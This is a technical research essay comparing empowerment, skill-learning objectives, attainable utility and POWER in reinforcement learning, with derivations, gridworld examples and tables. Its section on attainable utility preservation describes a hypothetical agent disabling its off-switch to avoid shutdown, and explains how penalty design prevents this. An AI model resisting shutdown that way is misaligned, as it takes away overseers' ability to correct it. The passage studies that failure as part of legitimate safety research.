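Yang and colleagues also assert, without a full proof, that a Wasserstein version of MISL gives the best average for a worst-case Wasserstein cost. A simple environment contradicts this. The agent starts in a hub with three rooms, each one step away, and $\gamma=0.9$. The average distance from the skills to their mean is largest with one skill for each room. Their mean is then 1.2 steps from each skill, but an agent that stays in the hub is only 0.9 steps from each. The KL version works because the mixture of the skills is also the best response to them. Grünwald and Dawid's theorem uses the best response instead of the mixture, and the two can differ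 for Wasserstein distance.

### Searching for an unknown goal

The theorem's adaptation model leaves out the work of discovering where the reward is. An earlier minimax result, in *Unsupervised Meta-Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Gupta, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2018), covers only that work. It applies to environments with deterministic dynamics and episodes of fixed length, where the reward is 1 for ending an episode in a single goal state. The agent explores with one fixed policy until an episode happens to end at the goal, and from then on it always returns there, without needing further episodes to learn how.

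If the exploration policy ends in state $g$ with probability $\rho_T(g)$, finding the goal $g$ takes $1/\rho_T(g)$ episodes on average, and Gupta and colleagues use this number as the regret. For a known distribution of goals $p(g)$, the best exploration policy ends in each goal with probability proportional to $\sqrt{p(g)}$. With two goals of probability 0.8 and 0.2, this means ending in them with probability 2/3 and 1/3, which takes 1.8 episodes on average. Ending in them equally often takes 2 episodes, and so does ending in them with probability 0.8 and 0.2.

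If the goal distribution is unknown, the worst-case goal is the least visited state, so a uniform distribution over final states is best. Connecting this result to mutual information requires assuming that some collection of skills has a uniform average distribution over final states and that each skill in it always ends in the same state. Every collection that maximizes the mutual information between skill and final state then has both properties. Gupta and colleagues use such skills to generate practice rewards, from which a meta-learning algorithm learns the search procedure. The skills there serve as a source of tasks, whereas in the theorem their average is the starting policy.

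In the corridor with a fixed episode length, the conditions hold and the average of the skills is the uniform distribution. The result doesn't cover the two-state environment, because that environment is random, but the same calculation shows how the criteria differ. If each run ends with probability 0.1 at every step, the average of the skills needs five runs on average to end in heads. "Always toss" needs two on average to end in either state, and is the best starting point for this kind of search.

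Gupta and colleagues restrict their analysis to agents that don't remember where they have already looked. In the corridor, such an agent needs three episodes on average to find the goal, while one that visits the cells in random order without repeats needs two.

### Choosing from a set of policies

Another minimax result concerns an agent that doesn't learn at all after the reward arrives. Zahavy, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering a set of policies for the worst case reward*, study rewards that are weighted sums of known features, with a weight vector $w$ of length at most 1. The agent prepares a set of policies and records the discounted average of the features under each one, called its successor features $\psi_i$. When $w$ arrives, it runs the policy with the highest return $\psi_i\cdot w$. It can also apply generalized policy improvement, which chooses the best action in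 each state according to all the policies' value estimates and never does worse. The aim is to maximize the return on the worst reward:

$$\max_{\{\psi_1,\dots,\psi_n\}}\;\min_{\|w\|\le 1}\;\max_i\;\psi_i\cdot w.$$

Zahavy and colleagues' algorithm finds the worst reward for the current set of policies, trains an optimal policy for that reward, adds the policy to the set and repeats. They prove that the worst-case return strictly improves in every round until no new policy can raise it.

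If each feature indicates one state, the successor features are the state distribution $\rho$. By a minimax argument, the worst-case return of a set of skills is minus the length of the shortest vector that can be made by mixing their state distributions. In the corridor, go-left alone has a worst-case return of −0.906. Adding go-right raises this to −0.644, and then adding staying in the middle raises it to −0.577. The worst reward is then equally negative in all three cells, and the algorithm stops with the same three skills as MISL.

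In the two-state environment, the algorithm can stop after a single policy, "always toss". The worst reward for this policy is −0.707 in both states, and every other policy also earns −0.707 on it. Adding policies cannot improve the worst-case return, so the set is optimal by this criterion. But it prepares poorly for a reward of 0.707 in tails and −0.707 in heads, on which "always toss" earns 0 and "never toss" earns 0.707. Regret would include this difference, whereas worst-case return depends only on the rewards for which even the best policy does badly.

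## Whether empowerment is a worst-case attainable utility

In the theorem of Eysenbach and colleagues, an adversary picks the reward, and the value of the game is the empowerment of the start state. That value measures a loss, and no fixed class of rewards turns it into a worst-case attainable utility. Empowerment therefore doesn't measure how well an agent in that state could do under the worst possible reward, and it isn't a worst-case counterpart to POWER.

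The formula for empowerment as an information radius appears in Ji et al., the game in Eysenbach et al., and attainable utility in Turner et al. None of these papers compares empowerment with worst-case attainable utility. The comparisons below are new derivations from the published definitions, except where a source is credited.

### Two functions of the reachable set

For a state $s$ and a reward $r$, attainable utility and empowerment are

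$$V_s(r)=\max_{\rho\in P(s)}\rho\cdot r,\qquad \mathcal E(s)=\min_q\max_{\rho\in P(s)}D(\rho\,\|\,q).$$

Attainable utility and empowerment both depend on the state only through $P(s)$, and both involve a maximum over it. So if $P(s')$ contains $P(s)$, then $s'$ has at least as much attainable utility for every reward, and at least as much empowerment, as $s$ does.

For attainable utility, the converse also holds. Suppose $s'$ does at least as well as $s$ on every reward, but some $\rho_0$ in $P(s)$ lies outside $P(s')$. Because $P(s')$ is convex and closed, a plane separates it from $\rho_0$. The plane's coefficients define a reward on which $\rho_0$ earns more than anything reachable from $s'$, which contradicts the assumption. So one state is at least as good as another for every reward exactly when its reachable set contains the other's. When it does, empowerment ranks the two states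 the same way or ties them.

Agents with different options can have the same empowerment. In the corridor where waiting in the middle sometimes fails, removing the option to wait would not change an agent's empowerment, but the agent would earn less whenever waiting is the best policy.

When neither set contains the other, each state is better than the other under some reward. In the original corridor, the middle cell has more empowerment than the left end, but a reward in the left cell is worth 0.9 from the middle and 1 from the left end.

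### The case for the identification

Here is the best argument for treating empowerment as a worst-case attainable utility. At a fixed state, the theorem gives

$$\mathcal E(s)=\min_{\rho\in P(s)}\max_r\Big[V_s(r)-\max_{\rho'\in P(s)}\big\{\rho'\cdot r-D(\rho'\,\|\,\rho)\big\}\Big].$$

This is the theorem's equation with the regret written out. It explicitly includes attainable utility and an adversary that can choose any reward.

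We can go further and write empowerment as the attainable utility of a single reward. In the two-state environment, the best reachable return on the adversary's log-ratio reward is exactly the capacity, 0.223. The general version is

$$\mathcal E(s)=\min_{\rho\in P(s)}\;\sup_{r:\;\sum_s\rho(s)e^{r(s)}\le 1}V_s(r).$$

To derive it, we fix a start $\rho$ and a target $\rho^+$. The Donsker–Varadhan formula shows that $\rho^+\cdot r$ is at most $D(\rho^+\|\rho)$ for every reward in this class, and the log-ratio $\ln(\rho^+/\rho)$ attains or approaches that bound. The highest attainable utility in the class is therefore the largest value of $D(\rho^+\|\rho)$ over reachable targets, and minimizing this over $\rho$ gives the information radius.

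The formula also shows why it is wrong to identify empowerment with a worst-case attainable utility. The adversary picks the reward with the *highest* attainable utility in the class. The lowest attainable utility has no lower bound. In the two-state environment, for example, the class includes rewards that punish tails arbitrarily severely, and every policy spends at least half its time in tails. "Worst" in the theorem refers to the agent's loss, which is large when the agent could have done very well but wasn't prepared to.

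### The game's value is a cost

Suppose the agent can choose to end up in any of $K$ out of ten rooms with certainty. If we ignore the start state and the discount, $\rho$ is just the distribution over final rooms. The best initial distribution is an even mixture of the $K$ reachable rooms, and the game's value is $\ln K$. If the adversary puts a very large reward in one reachable room, the agent moves all its probability there. Its regret after adapting is zero, but the move adds $\ln K$ nats to its loss. The worst-case loss therefore comes entirely from adaptation and equals the information needed to specify one of the $K$ rooms.

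With $K=1$, the agent is in a dead end with only one possible future, so its empowerment is zero. Its worst-case regret is also zero, because it has no other option to choose. But it gets nothing if the reward is in any of the other nine rooms. An agent that can reach all ten rooms has a worst-case loss of 2.30 nats, but it collects the full reward whichever room the reward is in.

The dead end is therefore the best possible state by the game's standard, and an agent that could choose its state to minimize the game's value would trap itself there.

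Seeking empowered states does the opposite, and the distinction between potential and effective empowerment explains how this is compatible with the theorem. For an agent that maximizes potential empowerment, the objective is

$$\max_s\mathcal E(s)=\max_s\;\min_{\rho\in P(s)}\;\max_r A(\rho,r),$$

so it moves to where the unavoidable loss is greatest. In the corridor, moving from an end to the middle raises that loss from 0.78 to 0.87 nats. Learning skills leaves the state alone, and the average of the skills is the start that minimizes the worst-case loss there. The guarantee supports this second activity and gives no reason for the first.

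An agent may still have good reasons to seek empowered states, since more options usually mean higher attainable utility, which might justify a larger adaptation cost. Regularized regret can't account for this tradeoff because it subtracts the agent's return from the best return available in the same state. If a move lowers both equally, the regret stays the same.

### Measuring regret against a fixed benchmark

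Someone who equates empowerment with worst-case attainable utility might object that the dead end only looks good because the benchmark shrank along with the agent's options. If an agent walks into a locked room, they would say, its regret should include the nine rooms it gave up.

In *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems*, Halpern and Leung (2015) distinguish the menu of plans against which a person measures regret from the menu of plans that are still feasible. The first may include *forgone opportunities*, plans that earlier actions have ruled out. Consequentialists consider it irrational to care about these, but Halpern and Leung reply that leaving them out can produce worse behaviour. In their example, a student keeps putting off studying unless the menu includes forgone plans. They prove that a regret minimizer who keeps forgone opportunities in the menu, and learns nothing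 new over time, never reverses an earlier preference about what to do next.

In the game of Eysenbach and colleagues, the benchmark set and the set available to the agent are both $P(s)$. We could instead use a fixed benchmark set $B$, such as everything that was reachable before a move, while the agent still adapts within what it can reach now.

If the agent can still reach everything in $B$, the value of the game is the information radius of $B$. The adversary can target any distribution in $B$, the agent can adapt to it, and the agent can still start from the average of the optimal skills for $B$. The value is therefore the same for every state from which all of $B$ is reachable, no matter how many options beyond $B$ the state offers.

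If the agent can no longer reach some part of $B$, some reward $r$ has a higher best return in $B$ than in the current reachable set. No adaptation can close this gap, and multiplying $r$ by $k$ multiplies the gap by $k$, so the value is infinite.

With unrestricted rewards, the fixed benchmark therefore only tests whether the agent has lost something. It is also extremely strict. An agent that steps left from the middle of the corridor and immediately returns spends 0.91 of its discounted time in the middle, when it could have spent all of its time there. The adversary can make the loss from the missing 0.09 as large as it likes.

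Bounding the rewards fixes this. If there is also no adaptation penalty and the agent chooses its best remaining policy, its regret on $r$ is the benchmark's return minus $V_s(r)$. Suppose the benchmark gets the same return on every reward in the class, as it does when all ten rooms used to be open and the reward is 1 in a single room. The regret is then largest where $V_s(r)$ is smallest, so minimizing the worst-case regret means maximizing the worst-case attainable utility. The reply does lead to the quantity its defender wanted, but that quantity is no longer related to channel capacity.

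### Attainable utility in the literal worst case

For a class of rewards $\mathcal R$, the worst-case attainable utility of a state is

$$W_{\mathcal R}(s)=\min_{r\in\mathcal R}V_s(r).$$

The reward class has to fix the scale and zero point of the rewards. Otherwise the adversary can subtract an arbitrarily large constant from every state's reward, which makes $W$ minus infinity everywhere. Zahavy and colleagues, for example, limit reward vectors to length at most 1. Their score applies to a chosen set of policies, and expanding that set to all reachable policies gives $W$.

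The table compares these measures for the ten rooms. A single-room reward is 1 in one room and 0 elsewhere. The last row adds a state from which the agent ends up in a uniformly random room whatever it does.

| Situation | Empowerment (nats) | Worst single-room reward | Average over single-room rewards | Average with independent uniform rewards | Worst reward vector of length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
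| $K=1$ | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.50 | −1.00 |
| $K=2$ | 0.69 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.67 | −0.71 |
| $K=9$ | 2.20 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.90 | −0.33 |
| $K=10$ | 2.30 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.91 | −0.32 |
| Random room | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.50 | −0.32 |

When the agent has a choice, the first column is $\ln K$, the usual value for a deterministic environment. The averages are $K/10$ and $K/(K+1)$; the second is the expected maximum of $K$ independent uniform draws.

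Over single-room rewards, the worst case is zero for every $K$ below 10, because the adversary puts the reward in a closed room. Going from one open room to nine raises empowerment from 0 to 2.20 nats but leaves the worst case at zero. The worst case rises to 1 only when the tenth room opens, which adds just 0.11 nats of empowerment. The two measures can also rank cases in opposite orders. The random room has no empowerment, but its worst case is 0.1, compared with 0 for an agent that can choose among nine rooms.

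With reward vectors of length 1, the worst case rises with the number of open rooms $K$, as empowerment does, but it does not distinguish choice from noise. The adversary does best by making all the open rooms equally bad, which gives a worst case of $-1/\sqrt K$. An agent in the random-room state scores as well as one that can choose among all ten rooms, because this criterion favours states from which the agent can spread itself evenly across rooms, whether by choice or through noise.

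To see whether another class of rewards $\mathcal R$ could do better, suppose that $\mathcal R$ is closed and bounded, so that the minimum exists, and that $W_{\mathcal R}$ is the same for any two states with equal empowerment. A state in which the agent has no choice has zero empowerment wherever it leads, so all such states must share one worst-case value, $c$.

In a state that leads to one particular room for certain, the worst-case attainable utility is the lowest reward that any function in $\mathcal R$ gives that room. This must equal $c$ for every room, so no function in $\mathcal R$ gives any room less than $c$. In the random-room state, the worst case is the lowest average reward over rooms, which must also be $c$. A reward function that never falls below $c$ and averages $c$ equals $c$ everywhere, so $\mathcal R$ contains a constant reward. Every state has attainable utility $c$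 under this reward and at least $c$ under every other function in $\mathcal R$, so $W_{\mathcal R}$ is $c$ in every state.

So a worst-case attainable utility that depends only on empowerment must be constant, which means it can't rank anything. The argument applies to every fixed class, as long as states where the agent has no choice can lead to different places.

A weaker relation does hold in one direction. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that being able to attain many separate goals forces empowerment to be high. Imagine an observer who sees where the agent ends up and guesses which goal it was pursuing. If the agent attains each of $N$ mutually exclusive goals with probability at least $w$ when it tries, and $w$ is at least $1/N$, the guess is right at least that often. Fano's inequality, which relates the error rate of a guess to the information behind it, then gives

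$$\mathcal E\;\ge\;\ln N-h(w)-(1-w)\ln(N-1),$$

where $h(w)=-w\ln w-(1-w)\ln(1-w)$. Their theorem uses the average probability of success, which is at least the worst-case probability $w$. For ten rooms, $w=0.9$ implies at least 1.76 nats of empowerment, and $w=0.5$ at least 0.51. With $w=0.1$ the bound is zero, which is just what the random room has.

Conversely, high empowerment does not guarantee high worst-case attainable utility. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues construct an environment in which a robot controls what a human's actions can affect. The human has four candidate goals, seven switches and three time steps, and the channel's output is the whole history of states. If the robot leaves the switches free and blocks the goals, the human can produce $8^3$ different histories, so their empowerment is 6.24 nats, but they can't attain any of the goals. If the robot freezes the switches and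 unblocks the goals, the human can attain every goal with certainty, but their empowerment is only 2.56 nats. Empowerment is therefore higher under the first arrangement, although every single-goal reward is worth 0 there and 1 under the second. Adding more switches can make the difference in empowerment arbitrarily large.

The same paper describes a measure, Heitzig and Potham's "individual power", that does match empowerment in the ten-room example. It is the logarithm of a sum over goals, where each term is the probability of attaining that goal raised to a chosen exponent. With $K$ open rooms, the sum is $K$, so the measure equals $\ln K$. Because the measure sums over all goals, its agreement with empowerment is a reason to look for a link between empowerment and *average* attainable utility.

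### Attainable utility preservation

Turner and colleagues introduced attainable utility to address cases where a designer gives an agent the wrong reward function and corrects it only after the agent has done something irreversible. Their example is a factory robot that breaks expensive equipment because of a mistake in its reward. They want the agent to have low regret on the *correct* reward over the whole process, so the broken equipment counts against the robot even after outcomes with intact equipment are no longer feasible.

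Their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), compares each action $a$ with a no-op action $\varnothing$, in which the agent does nothing. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions $R_1,\dots,R_n$. Let $Q_{R_i}(s,a)$ be the highest expected return on $R_i$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. The penalty is

$$\text{PENALTY}(s,a)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big|Q_{R_i}(s,a)-Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)\big|,$$

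and the agent maximizes

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a)=R(s,a)-\lambda\,\frac{\text{PENALTY}(s,a)}{\text{SCALE}(s)}.$$

SCALE is usually the sum of the $Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)$, which removes the arbitrary units of the auxiliary rewards. The weight $\lambda$ sets how cautious the agent is. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends the penalty from $Q$-values to arbitrary scoring functions and adjusts $\lambda$ while the agent runs to limit how often undesirable outcomes occur over the long run.

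If rewards depend only on the state and moves are deterministic, the immediate reward cancels, and each term is proportional to the difference in $V(R_i)$ between the states that the action and the no-op lead to. Suppose there is one auxiliary reward for each cell, and an agent in the middle of the corridor steps left. AUP counts the rise in attainable utility from 0.9 to 1 for the left cell, as well as the falls from 1 to 0.9 for the middle cell and from 0.9 to 0.81 for the right cell.

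The auxiliary rewards don't have to resemble the correct one. In gridworld experiments, Turner and colleagues drew each state's auxiliary reward at random between 0 and 1. They used 30 auxiliary reward functions by default but found that five were enough to prevent side effects in a task where the agent could irreversibly push a crate into a corner. They take this as evidence that attainable utilities for different rewards tend to rise and fall together.

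Increases in attainable utility are penalized to discourage the agent from resisting correction, even though a designer would not mind it becoming better at the correct task. Suppose that doing nothing would lead to the agent's shutdown. Disabling the off-switch raises its attainable utility for almost every reward compared with being shut down, so a penalty on decreases alone would allow it. Of the variants that Turner and colleagues tested in five gridworlds, only the full method got the best outcome in all five, and the version that penalized only decreases failed in the off-switch gridworld.

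The comparison also has to extend far enough into the future. If shutdown is two steps away, an agent can avoid it by disabling the switch now or after waiting a step. For an auxiliary reward of 1 per step of staying on, the one-step penalty is therefore only 1. A comparison with actual shutdown would give a penalty of $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 250 at the paper's discount factor of 0.996. The successful version therefore uses a model to compare the results nine steps later.

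The choice of benchmark also affected behaviour in Turner and colleagues' experiments. When they compared each state with the starting state, the agent interfered with a pallet that was already moving, because it counted ordinary change as a loss. When they compared each state with a world in which the agent had never acted, the agent rescued a vase from a conveyor belt, collected its reward and put the vase back to be destroyed. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment avoided both problems.

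Amodei and co-authors earlier proposed preventing side effects by minimizing empowerment, on the theory that an agent with less control does less damage. Turner and colleagues object that empowerment is too sensitive to how the designer encodes the actions. The ten rooms suggest a further problem, which is that empowerment can stay the same while the set of reachable rooms changes completely. Suppose doing nothing leaves rooms 1 to 5 open, and some action leaves only rooms 6 to 10 open. Empowerment is $\ln 5$, or 1.61 nats, either way, while attainable utility changes from 1 to 0 for five of the single-room rewards and from 0 to 1 for the other five. With many random auxiliary rewards, the AUP penalty is about 18% of SCALE. The attainable utilities for all rewards together determine the reachable set, so a large enough collection of auxiliary rewards can detect any change in the set, whereas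 empowerment detects only changes in its radius.

AUP isn't a worst-case criterion, however. It adds up changes over many rewards, so a total loss on one of them can add little to the penalty. Closing the tenth room lowers the worst single-room attainable utility from 1 to 0, but with random auxiliary rewards the penalty is only about 1% of SCALE.

The two approaches differ most in how they treat dead ends. Minimizing empowerment gives the agent a reason to enter one. In Turner and colleagues' gridworlds, reaching the goal ends the episode, after which every auxiliary utility is zero. The penalty for that final step equals SCALE, so the agent's net reward for reaching the goal is $1-\lambda$. When $\lambda$ was above 1, the agent never went to the goal.

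## When empowerment and average attainable utility disagree

A worst-case attainable utility can't be a function of empowerment unless it is the same in every state. But Ji and colleagues prove that a state with high empowerment also has high attainable utility on average if each state's reward is random and independent of the others. Their result is a lower bound, so it doesn't rule out the two measures ranking states in opposite orders.

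### A lower bound for random rewards

Draw the reward of each state $s$ independently from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance $1/b(s)$, where $b$ is a fixed distribution over states, usually the uniform one. The agent sees the reward function and runs whichever of its learned skills earns the most. Its average return satisfies

$$J=\mathbb E_r\Big[\max_z\rho(\cdot\mid z)\cdot r\Big]\;\ge\;\frac{I(s;z)}{c\sqrt{2\pi}}\approx\frac{I(s;z)}{2.02},\qquad c=\max_{x>0}\frac{\ln(1+x)}{\sqrt x}\approx0.805.$$

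The best learned skill can't do better than the best reachable policy, so $J$ is at most the average attainable utility $\mathbb E_r[V_s(r)]$. This bound holds for any set of skills, including one that achieves capacity, so a state's average attainable utility is at least about half its empowerment.

This choice of variance makes the result independent of how finely the environment is divided into states. Suppose each state is split into two halves, and the agent divides its time equally between them. Each half has half the original $b$, so its reward has twice the variance, and the return has the same distribution as before. With unit variance everywhere, the split would halve the variance of the return. However, rewards become large in large environments. In a grid of 25 cells with uniform $b$, they have a standard deviation of 5. For rewards of unit variance, the bound must be divided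 by $\sqrt{|S|}$.

The proof compares both sides with the distance of the skills from their average $\bar\rho$:

$$\|u_z\|^2=\sum_s\frac{(\rho(s\mid z)-\bar\rho(s))^2}{b(s)}.$$

For any skill $z$, the best skill earns at least the larger of the returns from $z$ and $\bar\rho$. The larger of two numbers is half their sum plus half their absolute difference. Both returns have mean zero, so the expected value of the larger one is half the expected absolute difference. The difference is normal with variance $\|u_z\|^2$, which gives $J\ge\|u_z\|/\sqrt{2\pi}$. This bound holds for every skill, so it also holds with $\|u_z\|$ replaced by its root mean square over skills.

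The second step bounds the mutual information by the same root mean square. Mutual information is the average divergence between what an observer believes about the skill after seeing a state and what they believed before. In state $s$, this divergence is at most

$$\ln\big(1+\chi^2(s)\big)\le c\sqrt{\chi^2(s)},\qquad \chi^2(s)=\sum_z p(z)\Big(\frac{\rho(s\mid z)}{\bar\rho(s)}-1\Big)^2.$$

Averaging over states with weights $\bar\rho(s)$ and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives $I(s;z)\le c\,\big(\sum_z p(z)\|u_z\|^2\big)^{1/2}$. Combining the two steps proves the theorem.

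### How loose the bound is

Suppose the agent can end up in any of $K$ rooms with certainty, the start state is ignored, and $b$ is uniform over the rooms. The average return is $\sqrt K$ times the expected maximum of $K$ standard normal draws, and the bound is $\ln K/2.02$. The return and the bound are 0.80 and 0.34 for two rooms, 2.06 and 0.69 for four, and 25.1 and 2.28 for a hundred. Ji and colleagues also find that the bound loosens as the number of targets grows. With four rooms, nearly all the slack comes from the first step, which compares the best skill with only two alternatives.

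Noise loosens the bound too. In another of their experiments, an agent starts at the centre of four absorbing states, and the authors vary how strongly each action favours its own target. Suppose an action reaches its target with probability $t$ and otherwise leads to one of the four at random:

| $t$ | Mutual information (nats) | Lower bound on return | Average return of best skill |
|---|---|---|---|
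| 1 | 1.386 | 0.69 | 2.06 |
| 0.5 | 0.313 | 0.16 | 1.03 |
| 0.1 | 0.014 | 0.007 | 0.21 |

The return shrinks in proportion to $t$ because it is linear in the state distribution. Mutual information shrinks roughly in proportion to $t^2$ when $t$ is small, because the KL divergence between two nearby distributions grows with the square of their difference.

A variation not in the paper, which modifies its proof, partly corrects for this. If $b$ equals the average of the skills, as it does here, the mutual information is at most the mean of $\|u_z\|^2$, so $J\ge\sqrt{I/2\pi}$. At $t=0.1$ this raises the bound from 0.007 to 0.047. The new bound is still less than a quarter of the true value.

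### Two states in opposite orders

This example compares two states from which the agent moves in one step to a room it can never leave. From state A it can reach either of two rooms with certainty. From state B it can aim at any of three rooms, and it reaches the one it aims at with probability 0.84 and each of the others with probability 0.08. Each room's reward is independent and uniform between 0 and 1.

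| | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment (nats) | 0.693 | 0.548 |
| Average attainable utility | 0.667 | 0.690 |

The table leaves out the time spent in the start state. Including it would multiply both empowerments by $\gamma$. POWER subtracts the start state's contribution to the return, so the second row is exactly the POWER of the two states. An agent maximizing empowerment should therefore go to A, while one that expects a random reward should go to B.

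At B, the best skill earns 0.76 times the largest of the three rewards plus 0.08 times their sum, so its average is $0.76\times0.75+0.08\times1.5=0.69$. Without any control over the outcome, the agent would average 0.5. Perfect aim would raise this average by 0.25, but the actual aim raises it by only 0.19, so noise removes about a quarter of the benefit. Noise also roughly halves the information, from $\ln3=1.099$ to 0.548 nats. The information falls by a larger share because an agent that misses still collects the reward in the room where it lands, but an observer who sees that room will guess the wrong skill.

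Ji and colleagues make the same point with a hit rate of 23/30, or about 0.77, at the second state, B. The first state, A, has mutual information of 0.69 nats and an average return of 0.80, while B has 0.39 nats and an average return of 0.95. However, they set $b$ uniform over each state's own targets, so the rewards have variance 3 at one state and 2 at the other. If both states have the same uniform rewards, the order doesn't reverse, because B averages 0.6625, just below A's 0.667. With a common reward distribution, the order reverses only when B's hit rate is between about 0.78 and 0.90. Above that range, B also has more empowerment.

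Empowerment is a radius measured in KL divergence, whereas $J$ is a Gaussian width, which measures how far a set extends, on average, in a random direction. A triangle with blurred corners can have a larger Gaussian width than a segment with sharp ends, even when its empowerment is lower.

In a large class of comparisons, the two measures can't rank states in opposite orders. Turner and colleagues study pairs of states where the options at one include a copy of the options at the other, up to swapping the names of states. They prove that the first state has at least as much POWER when rewards are drawn independently from the same distribution. That state also has at least as much empowerment, because renaming states doesn't change any divergence and enlarging a reachable set can't reduce its radius. A and B fall outside this class because B's three noisy outcomes don't let the agent choose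 between two rooms with certainty, and A's two outcomes don't reach a third room.

### Smooth and uneven rewards

The lower bound fails when rewards are not independent. In a continuous space, nearby places usually have similar rewards, and Ji and colleagues show that empowerment can then be unlimited even though choosing between skills is almost worthless.

The construction begins with a start state and $K$ absorbing targets, one for each skill. Each target identifies its skill, but the start state gives no information about the skill and takes up a fraction $1-\gamma$ of the discounted time, so empowerment is $\gamma\ln K$. With a continuum of targets, empowerment is infinite, because dividing them into $n$ equal groups gives at least $\gamma\ln n$ nats for any $n$.

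If all the targets lie inside a ball of radius $\varepsilon$ and rewards change by at most 1 per unit of distance, any two targets are at most $2\varepsilon$ apart, so the returns of any two skills differ by at most $2\gamma\varepsilon$. With $\gamma=0.9$, a million targets and a radius of 0.01, empowerment is 12.4 nats, but the best skill's return exceeds the worst's by at most 0.018. These skills are nearly identical when measured by Wasserstein distance, which Yang and colleagues used to separate skills.

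The earlier theorem avoids this problem by treating two points a hair's breadth apart as unrelated. It gives them independent rewards, and their variance grows with the number of points. To see what happens under other assumptions, let the rescaled rewards $\sqrt{b(s)}\,r(s)$ have covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The lower bound becomes

$$J^\Sigma\;\ge\;\sqrt{\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)}\;\frac{I(s;z)}{c\sqrt{2\pi}},$$

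where $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue, the variance in the direction where rewards vary least. Independent rewards have $\lambda_{\min}=1$. For smooth rewards it is close to zero, since the difference between two neighbouring rewards hardly varies at all.

Ji and colleagues also show that the benefit of choosing can vanish. They keep the start state and its $K$ targets, fix the total variance of the rewards, and put all of that variance in a direction perpendicular to every difference between a skill and the average. Every skill then earns the same return, which in this environment means that all $K$ targets have equal rewards. Mutual information is still $\gamma\ln K$, but $J^\Sigma$ is zero.

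The construction is contrived, but it illustrates a real problem. A state that leads to a hundred rooms people value equally has more empowerment than one that leads to two rooms people value differently. In the example from Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, the human's seven switches correspond to the hundred rooms. More skills or better training won't help, because empowerment doesn't depend on which differences matter to people.

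POWER does include such information through its reward distribution, so it is only as good as that distribution. Turner and colleagues point out that if the distribution rewards only an inescapable terminal state, that state has maximal POWER. Their general theorems therefore consider every way of reassigning a distribution's rewards to different states. If one state's options include a copy of another's, the first state has greater POWER under at least as many of these reassignments as the second does.

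### Turner and colleagues' objections to empowerment

Before Ji and colleagues' results, Turner and colleagues argued against empowerment as a measure of power. They criticized the original $n$-step version, and the skill-based definition addresses some of their objections.

The horizon $n$ in $n$-step empowerment is arbitrary and unrelated to the agent's discount factor. Empowerment also may not converge as $n$ grows. For example, an agent might have to move at every step, from a hub to one of two side rooms and then back. Its empowerment at the hub then alternates forever between $\ln 2$ for odd $n$, when it can end up in either side room, and zero for even $n$, when it must be back in the hub.

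The skill-based definition uses the discount factor instead of $n$, which answers both objections. The agent in the hub then has an empowerment of $\frac{\gamma}{1+\gamma}\ln2$, which approaches 0.35 nats as $\gamma$ approaches 1. The limit always exists in a finite environment, because the state distribution of each deterministic policy converges and capacity depends continuously on those distributions.

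The remaining objection is that empowerment ignores control over the path. Suppose an agent passes through one of two intermediate rooms and then stays in one of two final rooms. From one starting state, the choice of intermediate room also determines the final room. From another, the agent can choose the final room separately, so it can collect one reward in the left intermediate room and another in the right final room. Collecting both may be impossible from the first starting state, yet $n$-step empowerment is $\ln2$ from both states for every $n$.

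The skill-based definition has the same problem. The observer still sees a single state, which reveals at most one binary choice, so empowerment is $\gamma\ln2$ from both starts. The second start has a strictly larger reachable set with the same radius, and its POWER is higher. With $\gamma=0.9$ and uniform rewards, it is 0.667, compared with 0.651 for the first start.

Turner and colleagues suggest that letting the observer see the whole trajectory might fix empowerment, and here it would, giving $\ln4$ against $\ln2$. They still consider POWER better suited to Markov decision processes because its definition uses optimal value directly. A drawback of using the whole trajectory is that it counts distinctions that may be irrelevant to the outcome.

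Both measures can count abilities that an agent has no realistic way of using. Turner and colleagues observe that some policy picks the winning lottery ticket, but that this hardly gives you the power to win the lottery. They illustrate this with a state that has an astronomical number of actions. One action leads to a first outcome, another to a second, and all the rest to a third. An agent that doesn't know which two actions are special can in practice reach only the third outcome, so it would have more usable choice at a state where half the actions lead to one outcome and half to another.

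They therefore define a version of POWER that uses the policies an agent would actually choose for each reward. This version is the counterpart of effective empowerment, which measures only the skills an agent has. The two measures can disagree for reasons unrelated to information or reward if the ideal version of one is compared with the practical version of the other.

### Reaching goals

Information and return are more closely linked when every task is to reach a particular state. Ji and colleagues interpret mutual information exactly in terms of waiting time. Suppose an agent repeatedly starts from the same state, runs a skill and stops at a random time. If it draws a new skill for each run, it needs $1/\bar\rho(s)$ runs on average to end in $s$. If it always runs skill $z$, it needs $1/\rho(s\mid z)$. Mutual information is how much sticking to one skill reduces the logarithm of this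 number on average. In an 8×8 grid divided by a wall, with $\gamma=0.95$, empowerment is highest near the opening, where committing to a direction saves the most time.

That average covers the states in which each skill tends to end, which may not be the goals that someone later sets. Modirshanechi, Eysenbach and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Goal-Conditioned RL and Unsupervised Skill Learning via Control-Maximization*, start from the goals instead. They distinguish three criteria for success and find a different information objective for each:

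| What earns reward | What the observer should see |
|---|---|
| Every visit to the goal, with discounting | The state at a random, geometrically distributed time |
| Being at the goal at exactly step $K$ | The state at step $K$ |
| First reaching the goal within $K$ steps | The discounted time of the first visit to each state |

The criteria can require different policies in the same environment. An agent that has to cross a river might jump, which is quick but rarely works, or take a bridge, which is slower but reliable. The better choice depends on the deadline and on how much an early arrival is worth.

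For the first two criteria, Modirshanechi and colleagues prove lower and upper bounds, in terms of average success, on the information that the observed state carries about the goal. The lower bound is the same Fano bound that Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use. The upper bound assumes that the agent reaches each goal at least as often when pursuing it as when pursuing any other.

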